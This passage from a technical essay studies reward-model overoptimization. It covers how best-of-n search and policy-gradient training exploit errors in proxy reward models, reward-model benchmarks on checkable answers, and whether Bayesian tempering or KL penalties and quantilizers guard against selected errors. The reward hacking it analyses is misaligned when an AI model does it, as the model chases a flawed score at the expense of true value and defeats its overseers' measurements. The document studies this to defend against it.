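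Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by a gold model, with either none of the labels or a random 25% of them wrong. They repeated each training run with four random seeds and used the proxies to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking appeared even when every label was right, and it was more pronounced with wrong labels or fewer pairs. In some runs true reward fell from the start, and in a few it fell or stayed level before rising.

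### The same worst error in two places

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a toy model to show that the location of an error can matter more than its size. In this toy model, a language model has only five possible outputs, and two proxies score them.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
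| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both proxies have a largest error of 0.9, which falls on the rarest output (e) for proxy A and the most common output (a) for proxy B. The chance that best-of-n picks an output is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the total base probability of outputs scoring no higher than it and G is the total for those scoring lower. For example, under proxy A, best-of-8 picks c with probability 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or 0.55. The next table gives the averages for the chosen output.

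| n | Proxy A: score | Proxy A: true value | Proxy B: score | Proxy B: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, searching through more options at first more than doubles the true value, but further search reverses the gain, and from n = 87 onwards the company would do better to pick at random. With proxy B, every extra option lowers the true value.

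An ordinary check would expose proxy B at once, because over the base distribution its average error is 0.44 and its correlation with true value is −0.43. Proxy A's error is harder to find. Its average error is −0.01 and its correlation is 0.93, and an analyst who inspected 100 ordinary outputs would have a 61% chance of not seeing e. Proxy A's error also does no damage until search is well under way.

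Wahi also computes two other kinds of search. With proxy A, a KL-regularized policy behaves much like best-of-n. Its true value peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty considered. The second search roughly models prompt editing by letting the probabilities shift only a limited distance in one of two directions. It ends at a true value of 0.60 with proxy A, because it can't concentrate entirely on e, and at 0.04 with proxy B. Limiting how far search can move helps against errors on rare outputs, but much less against errors on already common ones.

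### Reward models tested on checkable answers

Gui and colleagues looked for both kinds of failure in existing reward models, using tasks whose answers a computer can check. They tested each of 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, for a total of 65 pairs. Each prompt came with 32 answers from one of four language models. To measure performance at the top of the ranking, the researchers subtracted the average correctness of all 32 answers from that of the four the reward model scored highest.

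The difference was negative in six of the 65 pairs, all in programming. In the table, rank accuracy is how often a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would achieve 50%.

| Reward model, on programming | Rank accuracy | Top four answers against average, in points | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
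| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

After a correction for testing many pairs at once, the evidence remains strong for every model in the table except Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B.

Best-of-32 did clearly worse than a random choice with three reward models: Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B. Errors that are independent of true value can't make selection worse than random, whether their tails are light or heavy, so these models' errors must depend on whether the program is correct. Kwa and colleagues had found light-tailed scores in a Starling model of the same size, which is a reason not to treat light tails as evidence of safety. In Gui and colleagues' data, too, the spread of the top scores did not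 predict which models would fail.

Most of these failures resemble proxy B more than proxy A. Rank accuracy was near or below chance in all six pairs, so a test on ordinary answers would have revealed the problem. Over all 65 pairs, rank accuracy predicted harmful search about as well as the measure of the top four answers. This need not hold in general. In one of their simulations, where errors were larger for worse options, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but true value still fell steeply after n = 32.

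The incorrect programs that the reward models scored highest were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs. More of them also ran without syntax errors and documented the function they defined. This doesn't show that any of these features caused the high scores.

The results also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Llama 3 8B wrote them, the four that the reward model Eurus-7B ranked highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average. Whether search exploits a fixed error in the reward model therefore depends partly on the candidates.

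A company could use such measurements to limit its search. Gui and colleagues chose a maximum n on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, this raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad pairs and 0.9 points across all 65. The method needs to know which answers are correct, so scores for unchecked answers would not have been enough to set the limit. All the answers came from models released in 2024, so the share of bad pairs may differ for current models.

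### Wrong scores that do no harm

Reinforcement learning does not respond to errors in the same way as best-of-n. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze policy gradient, the usual method for language models, which gradually makes outputs with above-average scores more probable. A language model converts a number for each output, called a logit, into a probability. In the simplest case they study, an output's logit grows at the rate

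π(y)·(U(y) − average U),

where π(y) is the output's current probability and the average is over the model's current outputs.

Two kinds of error are usually harmless under this rule. If a bad output's score is wrong but still below average, the model still moves away from that output. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because the factor π(y) keeps their influence small. This has been proved only for a limited training time, and the probability below which an error is negligible shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Under best-of-n, errors on improbable outputs can have a large effect when n is large. In Wahi's model with proxy A, output e has a base probability of 0.5%, but best-of-1,000 picks it 99% of the time.

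An error in the proxy can even speed up training. Suppose the best output is worth 1 and has probability 0.01, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has probability 0.2, and the rest are worth −1. With correct scores, the average is −0.62, so the logit of the best output grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and that of the mediocre one at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 17 times as fast. The model soon produces the mediocre output nearly every time and then improves very slowly. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, its logit falls instead, and the best output becomes the most likely one sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. No error can improve best-of-n, however, because ranking by true value already picks the best candidate from any set.

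The same mechanism appeared when a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to meet two requirements in each answer. When one requirement was much easier and each earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both requirements could teach the model to meet both.

They also trained four small language models against 13 reward models, with another reward model as the gold standard. Ordinary rank accuracy poorly predicted which reward model would produce the most improvement. An adjusted version, which ignores misrankings when the worse answer still scores below the language model's average, usually did better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4.

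### Noise, misfit and failure outside the training range

These experiments show that overoptimization can occur without wrong labels. Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled every pair consistently, and Khalaf and colleagues saw reward hacking in runs without label noise. But a proxy trained on a limited number of pairs also has errors that depend on which pairs it got. More pairs reduce those errors, while more parameters reduce a different kind by letting the model fit patterns that a smaller one can't. Both changes helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so both kinds of error probably contributed. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with equal accuracy on held-out pairs hold up equally well under optimization, however they reached that accuracy. If so, an analyst can't tell from the shape of the gold curve how much of the error is noise from training and how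 much is fixed misfit.

As in the refugee simulation, a second proxy trained on new pairs could separate the two. If it scored the first proxy's winners, only the misfit would recur in its scores.

Failure outside the training range is harder to isolate. During reinforcement learning, a language model both selects more strongly among familiar answers and moves towards unfamiliar ones, and a single gold curve combines the two effects. Gui and colleagues came closer to isolating this failure by keeping the answers and the reward model the same and changing only the format of the input. A reward model called Tulu scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Search caused no clear decline in correctness when the input was in the usual format, even if a placeholder replaced the problem. When they left out the problem and presented the answer as if a user had written it, correctness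 peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at n = 256. The unfamiliar format therefore seems to have mattered more than the missing problem. However, this failure occurred on unusual inputs rather than on extreme answers reached by search.

The choice of gold standard also limits the results. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, their shared error counts as true value in the experiment. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is the gap between their gold labels and what people want. Checkable answers avoid most of this problem, but only some tasks have them, and automatic tests can miss mistakes in a program.

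No test with a limited number of candidates can rule out a decline in a larger search. Gui and colleagues show that changing the true values in the top fraction δ of the ranking changes the average result of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the range of true values. If the true value is correctness and the change affects the top 1 in 10,000 answers, average accuracy changes by at most 0.3 percentage points at n = 32, which few tests could detect. At n = 10,000, the limit is 63 points.

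## What does tempering repair in a misspecified statistical model?

Ordinary Bayesian updating treats a model's errors as noise that more data will average out. Its posterior usually narrows as data accumulate, even if no parameter value in the model is correct. Tempering slows this narrowing by giving the data less weight. The tempered posterior is

p_η(θ | data) ∝ p(θ)·L(θ)^η,

where p(θ) is the prior and L(θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the data under parameter θ. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and setting η = 0 returns the prior. Statisticians also call this a generalized, fractional or power posterior, and they call η the learning rate.

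### What the power does to an estimated mean

Suppose an analyst takes n independent measurements of a quantity θ, with normal noise of known variance σ², and their average is ȳ. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−n(ȳ − θ)²/(2σ²)), so raising it to the power η multiplies the exponent by η. With a flat prior, the tempered posterior is a normal distribution with mean ȳ and variance

σ²/(ηn).

The power η therefore rescales the sample size. A hundred measurements at η = 0.4 give the same posterior spread as 40 measurements at η = 1, and the centre stays at ȳ. If the instrument reads 2 units too high, the posterior settles 2 units too high whatever the power.

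With an informative prior, tempering can move the posterior mean. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, σ² = 1, and four measurements average 2. The posterior mean is 1.60 at η = 1 and 1.33 at η = 0.5. With 400 measurements averaging 2, it is 1.995 and 1.990. At any fixed power, the prior's extra influence fades as data accumulate, so tempering can improve an estimate only while the prior still matters. In a model with many parameters, it can take a lot of data for that influence to fade.

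### Accurate data that make the estimate worse

Grünwald and van Ommen posted their main evidence for tempering in 2014 and published a revised journal version in 2017. In their simplest experiment, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, the input x is a random number between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both zero. The true relation is therefore the flat line y = 0. The analyst averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, with a prior that gives substantial weight to the simple ones, including the flat line. The model is wrong only in assuming that the noise is equally strong at every x.

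With 100 data points, ordinary Bayes fits a curve that swings well away from zero. It does well if the analyst deletes the 50 or so points at the origin, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line.

The main version of the experiment replaced the polynomials with 50 separate inputs, of which only four affected the outcome. Up to about 100 data points, ordinary Bayes had around three times the lowest achievable squared error. The posterior favoured models with far too many inputs and underestimated its prediction error. It recovered only with much larger samples, and it needed more data with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, but have not proved, that it might never recover with no limit on the number of inputs. When the noise really was constant, extra candidate inputs did no harm.

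The harm arises because Bayes' rule scores a model by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density the model gives to the outcome. In the main experiment, the noise variance is 0.05 away from the origin and averages 0.025 over all points, so the closest distribution in the model is a flat line with variance 0.025 everywhere. Suppose a second forecast has a tenth of that variance at the origin and the same variance elsewhere, but its mean is wrong by 0.22 away from the origin. Its log loss is lower by ½ ln 10, or 1.15, at each point at the origin and higher by 0.22²/(2 × 0.025), or about 1, at each of the others. Its overall log loss is therefore lower, although its squared error is twice as large.

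An average of many polynomials can make such a forecast, although no single polynomial in the model can, because each has constant noise. High-degree polynomials follow the noisy points closely, so they have a small noise variance. They nearly agree at the origin, where half the data lie, and disagree elsewhere. Their average forecast is therefore narrow at the origin and wider elsewhere, which resembles the real pattern of noise.

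Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the average predicts better, by log loss, than the best single member of the model, even though most of the members being averaged are poor. Andrew Barron proved that ordinary Bayes has low cumulative log loss even if the model is wrong, but the posterior can achieve this without concentrating on the best member. In one run, after about 90 data points, the average had beaten the best member by a margin that, under the Bayesian's own assumptions, had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or less than one in ten trillion.

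### How SafeBayes chooses the power

A smaller power helps because it corrects for underestimated noise. The points at the origin halve the estimated noise variance, so the model treats every other point as twice as informative as it is. If the noise variance is fixed at 0.025, raising the likelihood to the power η has the same effect on the fitted curve as changing that variance to 0.025/η. At η = 0.5 this gives 0.05, the correct value for the points that carry information.

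Grünwald and van Ommen give a more general argument. Let f* be the true density, f_θ the density under parameter θ, and f_best the closest density in the model. They define a second model with densities

f*·(f_θ/f_best)^η.

This model contains the true distribution, because the ratio is 1 at the closest parameter. Ordinary updating on it gives exactly the tempered posterior of the original model. The construction works if none of the new densities integrates to more than 1, which in the paper's setting is true for every η up to some critical value (0.5 in the fixed-variance example). Below that value, the usual theorems for correct models apply, so the posterior concentrates on the closest distribution, but learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/η.

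The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so the SafeBayes algorithm estimates a suitable power from the data. It tries a list of powers, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63, down to 1/256. For each power, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points, and records the average log loss on the next point for parameters drawn from that posterior. It then adds up these losses and chooses the power with the smallest total.

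SafeBayes chooses η by the average of the parameters' separate losses, so poor parameters raise the loss even when the averaged forecast is good. Suppose two equally likely parameters give the next outcome densities of 0.1 and 0.9. Their averaged forecast has a density of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, but their separate losses average 1.20. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead chose η by the loss of the averaged forecast, as a Bayesian normally would, η came out close to 1 and gave no improvement.

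In the polynomial illustration, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4, and it chose similar values in most runs of the main experiment. Its squared error quickly approached the lowest achievable value, and it soon identified the right number of inputs. It needed about twice as many data points as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. In the main experiment, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct.

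Part of this benefit is ordinary regularization. In one experiment, a regression on all 50 inputs, the tempered estimate is identical to the ridge regression estimate with a penalty of 1/η. Cross-validation on squared error also chose a good power if squared error was all that mattered, but the analyst couldn't learn from it how large the errors would be.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be difficult, and that an analyst who plotted the data would probably have picked a better model. The effect is smaller but still present if the easy points have a little noise. Rianne de Heide also found it in data on temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, where SafeBayes clearly outperformed ordinary Bayes.

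Grünwald and van Ommen point out in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"* that the convergence proof for SafeBayes requires a limit on how strongly any data point can favour one parameter over another. Normal regression models have no such limit, so the proof does not cover them. The power selected by SafeBayes also depends on the order of the data, even if that order is arbitrary.

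They say tempering helps an analyst find the closest distribution in the model, which for linear regression also has the smallest squared error. An analyst who cares only about log loss can keep ordinary Bayes. One who cares about absolute error needs a different likelihood, because the best constant forecast is then the median of the outcomes, while a normal model estimates their mean. If the aim is to understand the data, they recommend treating a power well below 1 as a sign that the model needs changing.

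### Choosing the power to make intervals honest

A misspecified posterior can be centred correctly but have the wrong width. Suppose the model for the normal mean assumes σ² = 1, but the real variance is 4. The posterior variance is then 1/n, while the sample average ȳ has variance 4/n. As a result, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. Setting η = 1/4 doubles the interval's width and restores 95% coverage.

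*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares SafeBayes with three other rules for choosing the power. Holmes and Walker choose the power so that the expected information gain from a tempered update on the real data equals the gain expected from an ordinary update if the model were correct. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to that of a bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the data and refits the model. Syring and Martin use resampled data to search for the power at which a 95% interval contains its target 95% of the time. With a large sample and a flat prior, the four rules give very different powers in this example.

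| Rule | Power chosen | Real coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 1 | 67% |
| Holmes and Walker | Approaches 1 as the prior widens | About 67% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1/4 | 95% |
| Syring and Martin | 1/4 | 95% |

SafeBayes leaves the power at 1 because, with a flat prior, a smaller power doesn't improve the centre and only scatters the parameter draws more widely. This is consistent with the method's purpose, which is to keep prediction loss low, because a wider interval for the mean doesn't reduce that loss.

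In Wu and Martin's simulations of linear and binary regression, Syring and Martin's rule tended to give the most reliable coverage. Martin co-wrote both papers. In some cases the misspecification was too severe for any of the rules. One difficulty is that a single power stretches every interval by the same factor. If the model understates the uncertainty of one coefficient and is right about another, any power that corrects the first interval will make the second too wide.

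These intervals are for the pseudo-true parameter, and their coverage is defined over repeated samples from the distribution that produced the data. A well-calibrated interval can therefore be reliable about the best line in the model even when every line in the model is wrong.

### Corrupted data and general losses

Miller and Dunson allow for the possibility that the recorded data differ slightly from the clean data that the model describes. Their coarsened posterior assumes only that the two are close, whereas ordinary Bayes assumes they are identical. Miller and Dunson argue that tempering approximates this posterior, as McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) explain.

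The normal mean shows why. Let corruption shift the average by a normal error with variance σ²/α, where a larger α means cleaner data. With a flat prior, the posterior variance becomes σ²/n + σ²/α, which is the same as tempering with

η = α/(α + n).

With α = 100, a sample of 100 measurements gets a power of 0.5 and counts as 50. A sample of 10,000 gets a power of about 0.01 and counts as 99. No sample counts as more than α measurements, so the posterior never narrows to a point.

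This protects conclusions against small differences between the recorded data and the model, but the analyst has to decide in advance how large those differences may be. With σ = 1 and α = 100, the allowance is a shift of about 0.1, which would be far too small for the instrument that reads 2 units too high.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker drop the assumption that the model describes the data. They define the target as the parameter with the smallest expected loss, under a loss the analyst chooses, and multiply the prior by e^(−η × total loss). If the loss is the log loss, the result is the tempered posterior. The formula has the same form as a KL-regularized policy.

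One reason for the exponential form is coherence. An analyst who updates on Monday's data and then on Tuesday's should reach the same beliefs as one who updates on both at once. Exponentials satisfy this because they turn a sum of losses into a product of factors. Wu and Martin also explain why a power, η, is needed. Measuring the loss in cents instead of dollars leaves the best parameter unchanged but multiplies the exponent by 100, so something must set the scale, although this argument does not determine the value of η.

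Updates are coherent only if the power stays the same as data arrive. Miller and Dunson's power shrinks with the sample size and SafeBayes re-estimates its power from the data, so neither is fully coherent. The justifications all lead to the same formula, but an analyst can't always satisfy them all at once.

### Does tempering change predictions?

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues argue that the choice of power hardly affects predictions unless the sample is small. They prove that as data accumulate, the tempered predictions approach those from the single best-fitting parameter, for every power in any fixed range that excludes zero. The result holds even if the model is misspecified, provided that the posterior concentrates on one parameter.

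The normal-mean example shows why. With σ² = 1 and a flat prior, the forecast for the next measurement has variance 1 + 1/(ηn). With 100 measurements, that is 1.010 at η = 1 and 1.025 at η = 0.4, so the forecast intervals differ in width by less than 1%. In simulations with powers from 0.01 to 100, McLatchie and colleagues found that accuracy was almost constant once the power exceeded a small threshold, which fell as the sample grew. Choosing the power by cross-validation was therefore unstable, and in small samples it mostly selected zero or infinity.

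Tempering also can't correct a forecast that a wrong model makes too narrow. If the real variance is 4 and the model assumes 1, then after 100 measurements a nominal 95% forecast interval contains the next measurement 67% of the time. Setting η = 1/4, which repaired the interval for the mean, raises this only to 68%. Wu and Martin have since proposed applying the power to the forecast density as well as to the posterior. In this example, the forecast variance then becomes 4(1 + 1/n), which is exactly right.

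A good reply to the main theorem is that it assumes concentration, so it leaves out Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, where ordinary Bayes fails because its posterior has not concentrated on the best parameter. The size of a moderate sample also depends on the model. 100 points are plenty for estimating one mean, but in the main experiment ordinary Bayes was only beginning to recover at about that number. McLatchie and colleagues agree that tempering can improve predictions in small samples.

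The theorem doesn't cover coarsened posteriors either. An extension allows the power η to shrink towards zero as the sample size n grows, but only if ηn still grows without limit, and Miller and Dunson's choice of η keeps ηn below α. The theorem is also about forecasts, so it doesn't count against using the power to correct intervals for parameters.

### Should the posterior settle on one parameter?

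A second objection accepts that tempering leads to the best single parameter and questions whether that is the right aim. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, compare two ways of choosing a distribution Q over parameters. The tempered posterior minimizes

average over the data of E_Q[−ln f_θ(x)] + D(Q‖prior)/(ηn).

The predictively oriented posterior, in its simplest form, minimizes

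average over the data of −ln E_Q[f_θ(x)] + D(Q‖prior)/n.

The first formula averages the losses of separate parameters, so with enough data Q concentrates on the parameter with the smallest loss. The second uses the loss of the averaged forecast, so if several parameters together predict better than any one of them, Q stays spread out no matter how much data there is.

In the earlier example, the model has variance 1, the data have variance 4, and we take the true mean to be 0. At any fixed power, the tempered posterior collapses onto θ = 0, giving a forecast variance of 1. The predictively oriented posterior approaches a normal distribution over θ with mean 0 and variance 3. Adding the model's variance of 1 gives a forecast variance of 4, which matches the data.

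A large sample determines the mean almost exactly, so this spread doesn't represent uncertainty about the mean. An analyst who wants to estimate the mean therefore has reason to prefer the posterior that collapses. McLatchie and colleagues also note that their posterior has no explicit formula, even for simple models, and that it has no simple rule for adding a new data point, so it lacks the coherence that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker wanted.

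The disagreement with Grünwald and van Ommen is partly about goals. A mixture that predicts better than every member of the model is a success by the second formula, but such a mixture caused the trouble in the polynomial experiment, where its log loss was excellent and its squared error was poor. The predictively oriented approach lets the analyst replace log loss with another way of scoring forecasts, so the analyst must first decide what the forecasts are for.

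### What the arguments take for granted

Both the case for tempering and the objections to it assume that the data come from one fixed source, and both judge success on that source. Grünwald and van Ommen average the squared error over new points from the process that produced the old ones, so half of the new points, like half of the old ones, lie at the origin. Wu and Martin measure coverage over repeated samples from one distribution. In both of their papers, McLatchie and colleagues compare forecasts with further observations from the same source. Miller and Dunson allow for slight errors in the recorded data, but not for a source that changes in response to the analyst's conclusions.

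In the polynomial experiment, the closest distribution in the model has a noise variance of 0.025, which is correct on average when half of the new points lie at the origin. If all later points lie away from the origin, the average squared error will be at least 0.05, twice the forecast. SafeBayes would not correct this underestimate, because it is designed to find the distribution with variance 0.025.

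## Does the case for tempering extend to errors that search selects?

The best reason to answer yes is that the two subjects share a formula. A tempered posterior gives each parameter a probability proportional to

prior probability × e^(η × log-likelihood),

and a KL-regularized policy gives each option a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(U/β).

The second formula has the same form as the first, with options replacing parameters, the proxy score replacing the log-likelihood, and 1/β replacing η. A large β keeps the policy close to the base, just as a small η keeps the posterior close to the prior.

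### How far the likeness goes

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue for this reading in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, a language model trained to maximize its average score should end up producing only the single highest-scoring text, even if the score measured human preferences perfectly. The penalty changes the goal to matching a whole distribution, as in Bayesian inference.

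The two distributions are also linked by what they optimize. The ordinary posterior minimizes expected log loss plus divergence from the prior, which is the KL-regularized objective with the signs reversed and β = 1. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that this property can justify the posterior even if every distribution in the model is wrong.

Methods carry over too. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use a sampling technique from Bayesian statistics to steer language models that they cannot retrain. They run several attempts at a task in parallel, drop unpromising ones along the way and duplicate promising ones, which approximates the KL-regularized policy. In three simulated environments, this method beat prompting alone and, with enough computation, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

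One argument for extending tempering to these errors is that statisticians lower η when they distrust the likelihood, so a chooser who distrusts the score should raise β. If two options are equally probable under the base and their scores differ by 2, the policy favours the higher scorer by 7.4 to 1 at β = 1, but only by 1.6 to 1 at β = 4. If the higher score is an error, it does less damage at β = 4.

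The advice is often good, but the arguments for tempering don't support it. As data accumulate, a tempered posterior settles on the pseudo-true parameter, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend tempering because ordinary Bayes was failing to get there. As β falls, a policy settles on the option with the highest score, which may be a terrible option. Tempering helps a posterior reach its target, whereas the penalty keeps a policy from reaching its target. (This contrast is an inference from the two formulas. None of these papers draws it.)

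Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior comes closer to the penalty because it never narrows to a point, but it allows only for small errors in the recorded data.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley take the reward as given and don't claim that the penalty corrects a wrong score. They say separately that a reward model is always a proxy, and that a language model can learn to exploit the proxy's mistakes. They distinguish two ways to fail: defining the wrong target distribution, and sampling badly from the right one. An error in U is a failure of the first kind, and better inference does not correct it.

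### Tempering the belief

Consider again the treatment whose outcome rises to 1 at t = 0.99 and falls to 0 at t = 1, with the fitted line U = st. Suppose the analyst has 300 evenly spread records, assumes noise with variance 1, and gives the slope s a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of the 300 treatments add up to about 100, so the expected slope is

0.995 × 100η/(100η + 1).

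| Power η | Forecast at t = 1 | Treatment chosen | Outcome | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 1 | 0 | 0.985 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 1 | 0 | 0.905 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.498 | 1 | 0 | 0.498 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 1 |

With a flat prior, the forecast would stay at 0.995 for every power above 0. With this prior, tempering lowers the forecast and therefore the disappointment, but the expected slope stays positive, so the company still picks t = 1. At η = 0, only the prior remains, and every treatment looks equally good.

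The company could instead draw a slope at random from the posterior and act on it. At η = 0.01, the slope would be negative 24% of the time, and the company would then pick t = 0, which is also worth nothing. As with refitting, no distribution over slopes, tempered or not, can single out 0.99 as the best treatment.

Tempering can also create a selected error, because a smaller power acts like a larger ridge penalty. In the ridge example from Bastani and colleagues, a refugee with score x has the outcome bx in either city, but nearly all past refugees went to city B. Suppose there are 10,000 records, 1% of them from city A, with noise variance 1 and standard normal priors. At η = 1, the data are enough to show that x matters equally in both cities, and the average false gain from targeting is about 0.004b per refugee. It rises to 0.033b at η = 0.1 and 0.13b at η = 0.01.

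These figures were calculated from Bastani and colleagues' model, which they did not use to study tempering. The few records from city A are the only evidence that x matters there too, and tempering gives them less weight along with the rest of the data.

### Softening the choice

A chooser can also keep the belief unchanged and choose less sharply. In the next table, the slope is 0.995 in every row, and the base is the even spread of past treatments.

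| Rule for choosing | Divergence from the base, in nats | Average forecast | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 0 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| KL-regularized, β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.579 | 0.580 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.895 | 0.860 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.01 | 3.60 | 0.985 | 0.630 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.001 | 5.90 | 0.994 | 0.10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.945 | 0.909 |
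| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| Highest forecast | unlimited | 0.995 | 0 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a treatment at random between 0.9 and 1. Its forecast value is 0.05 lower than the maximizer's, and its real value is 0.909 higher. Since the model is the same in every row, none of this gain comes from a better estimate.

Softening the choice helps here because only 1% of past treatments lie beyond the peak. Sampling from the top tenth by score raises that share to 10%, while sampling from the top hundredth raises it to 100%. If most past treatments had been beyond the peak, a mild preference for high scores would not have given this protection, because it keeps the company's choices close to ordinary past treatments.

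The right amount of softening also depends on where the error is. For q of at least 0.01, the average outcome of the quantilizer is

(2 − q − 0.01/q)/1.98,

which is highest at exactly q = 0.1. With the peak at 0.9, the best fraction would be 0.32, and with the peak at 0.999 it would be 0.03. The fitted slope hardly differs between a peak at 0.99 and one at 0.999, so the model gives almost no guidance on q.

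Tempering does affect choice in one way. A KL-regularized policy depends on the ratio of the expected slope to β, so halving the slope has the same effect as doubling β. If η = 0.01 reduces the slope from 0.995 to 0.498, then a policy with β = 0.01 behaves as if β were 0.02, and its average outcome rises. But the company could have doubled β without tempering the posterior. A quantilizer gets no benefit from tempering, because any positive slope gives the same ranking.

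### The premises of tempering, tested against search

One example can't show that the case for tempering never extends to selected errors. A more general test is to check which of the assumptions behind that case still hold under optimization. Most of the papers don't discuss search, so this comparison is an inference from their assumptions.

The case for tempering assumes that data come from a fixed source, but a decision-maker who acts on the model changes the source of later data. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* shows that the decision-maker's beliefs may then never settle. If each of two models does badly on data from the action it recommends, the decision-maker keeps losing confidence in whichever model is in use.

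Tempering can't change which model a given result favours, because η multiplies every shift in the log odds by the same factor. It can still affect where beliefs end up. In the example with two actions worth 0.6 and 0.2, the two wrong models each predict 1 for one action and −1 for the other. Suppose the noise has variance 1, and the chooser draws a model from its posterior each round and acts on it. On average, a result from the better action moves the log odds by 1.2η towards the first model, which recommends that action. A result from the worse action moves them by 0.4η towards the second model. The two effects balance when the first model has a probability of 25%.

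With a small η, the noise averages out before beliefs have moved far. Tempering therefore helps a chooser who starts from even odds, who will almost always settle on the better action. But a chooser who starts with less than 25% on the first model will almost always settle on the worse action, because tempering reduces the effect of noise without correcting a bad starting point.

A second assumption is that the model will be judged on data from the same source as the data used to fit it. For a linear model, Grünwald and van Ommen name two tasks that suit the pseudo-true parameter, which are predicting with small squared error and estimating how large that error will be. They do not include finding the input with the highest outcome. Grünwald's *Safe Probability* (2016) makes the more general point that a distribution may be safe for predicting some quantities and terrible for others, and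 does no harm if it is used only for the quantities it is safe for. An optimizer that searches over all inputs is likely to use it for unsafe quantities too.

In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian should base a decision on the pseudo-true value. They remove sampling error by assuming the decision-maker knows the exact distribution of the data. In one example, a researcher fits a logistic curve to outcomes at several inputs and wants the outcome at two inputs that have never occurred. If the curve may be wrong in any way, every answer is compatible with the data. The posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only under special priors that treat the misspecification as negligible, and small changes to those priors can undo this concentration.

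They also construct intervals for the true value without assuming a limit on the size of the misspecification. The width depends on how badly the model fits the data, and the guarantee holds on average over priors that favour no direction of misfit. In the straight-line example, such an interval would probably be much too narrow. The line's typical error on past treatments is 0.058, but its error at t = 1 is about 17 times as large, because the misfit lies almost entirely in one direction, which the optimizer selects.

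Evidence in a Bayesian update also accumulates. Each new record adds a term to the log-likelihood, and tempering controls how fast the total grows. A proxy, however, gives each option one score, and scoring the option again returns the same number. In inference, n counts records, while in best-of-n it counts options. A bigger search adds hypotheses without adding evidence about them, so there is no growing overconfidence from repeated data for tempering to slow.

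### Choosing the power from the right outcomes

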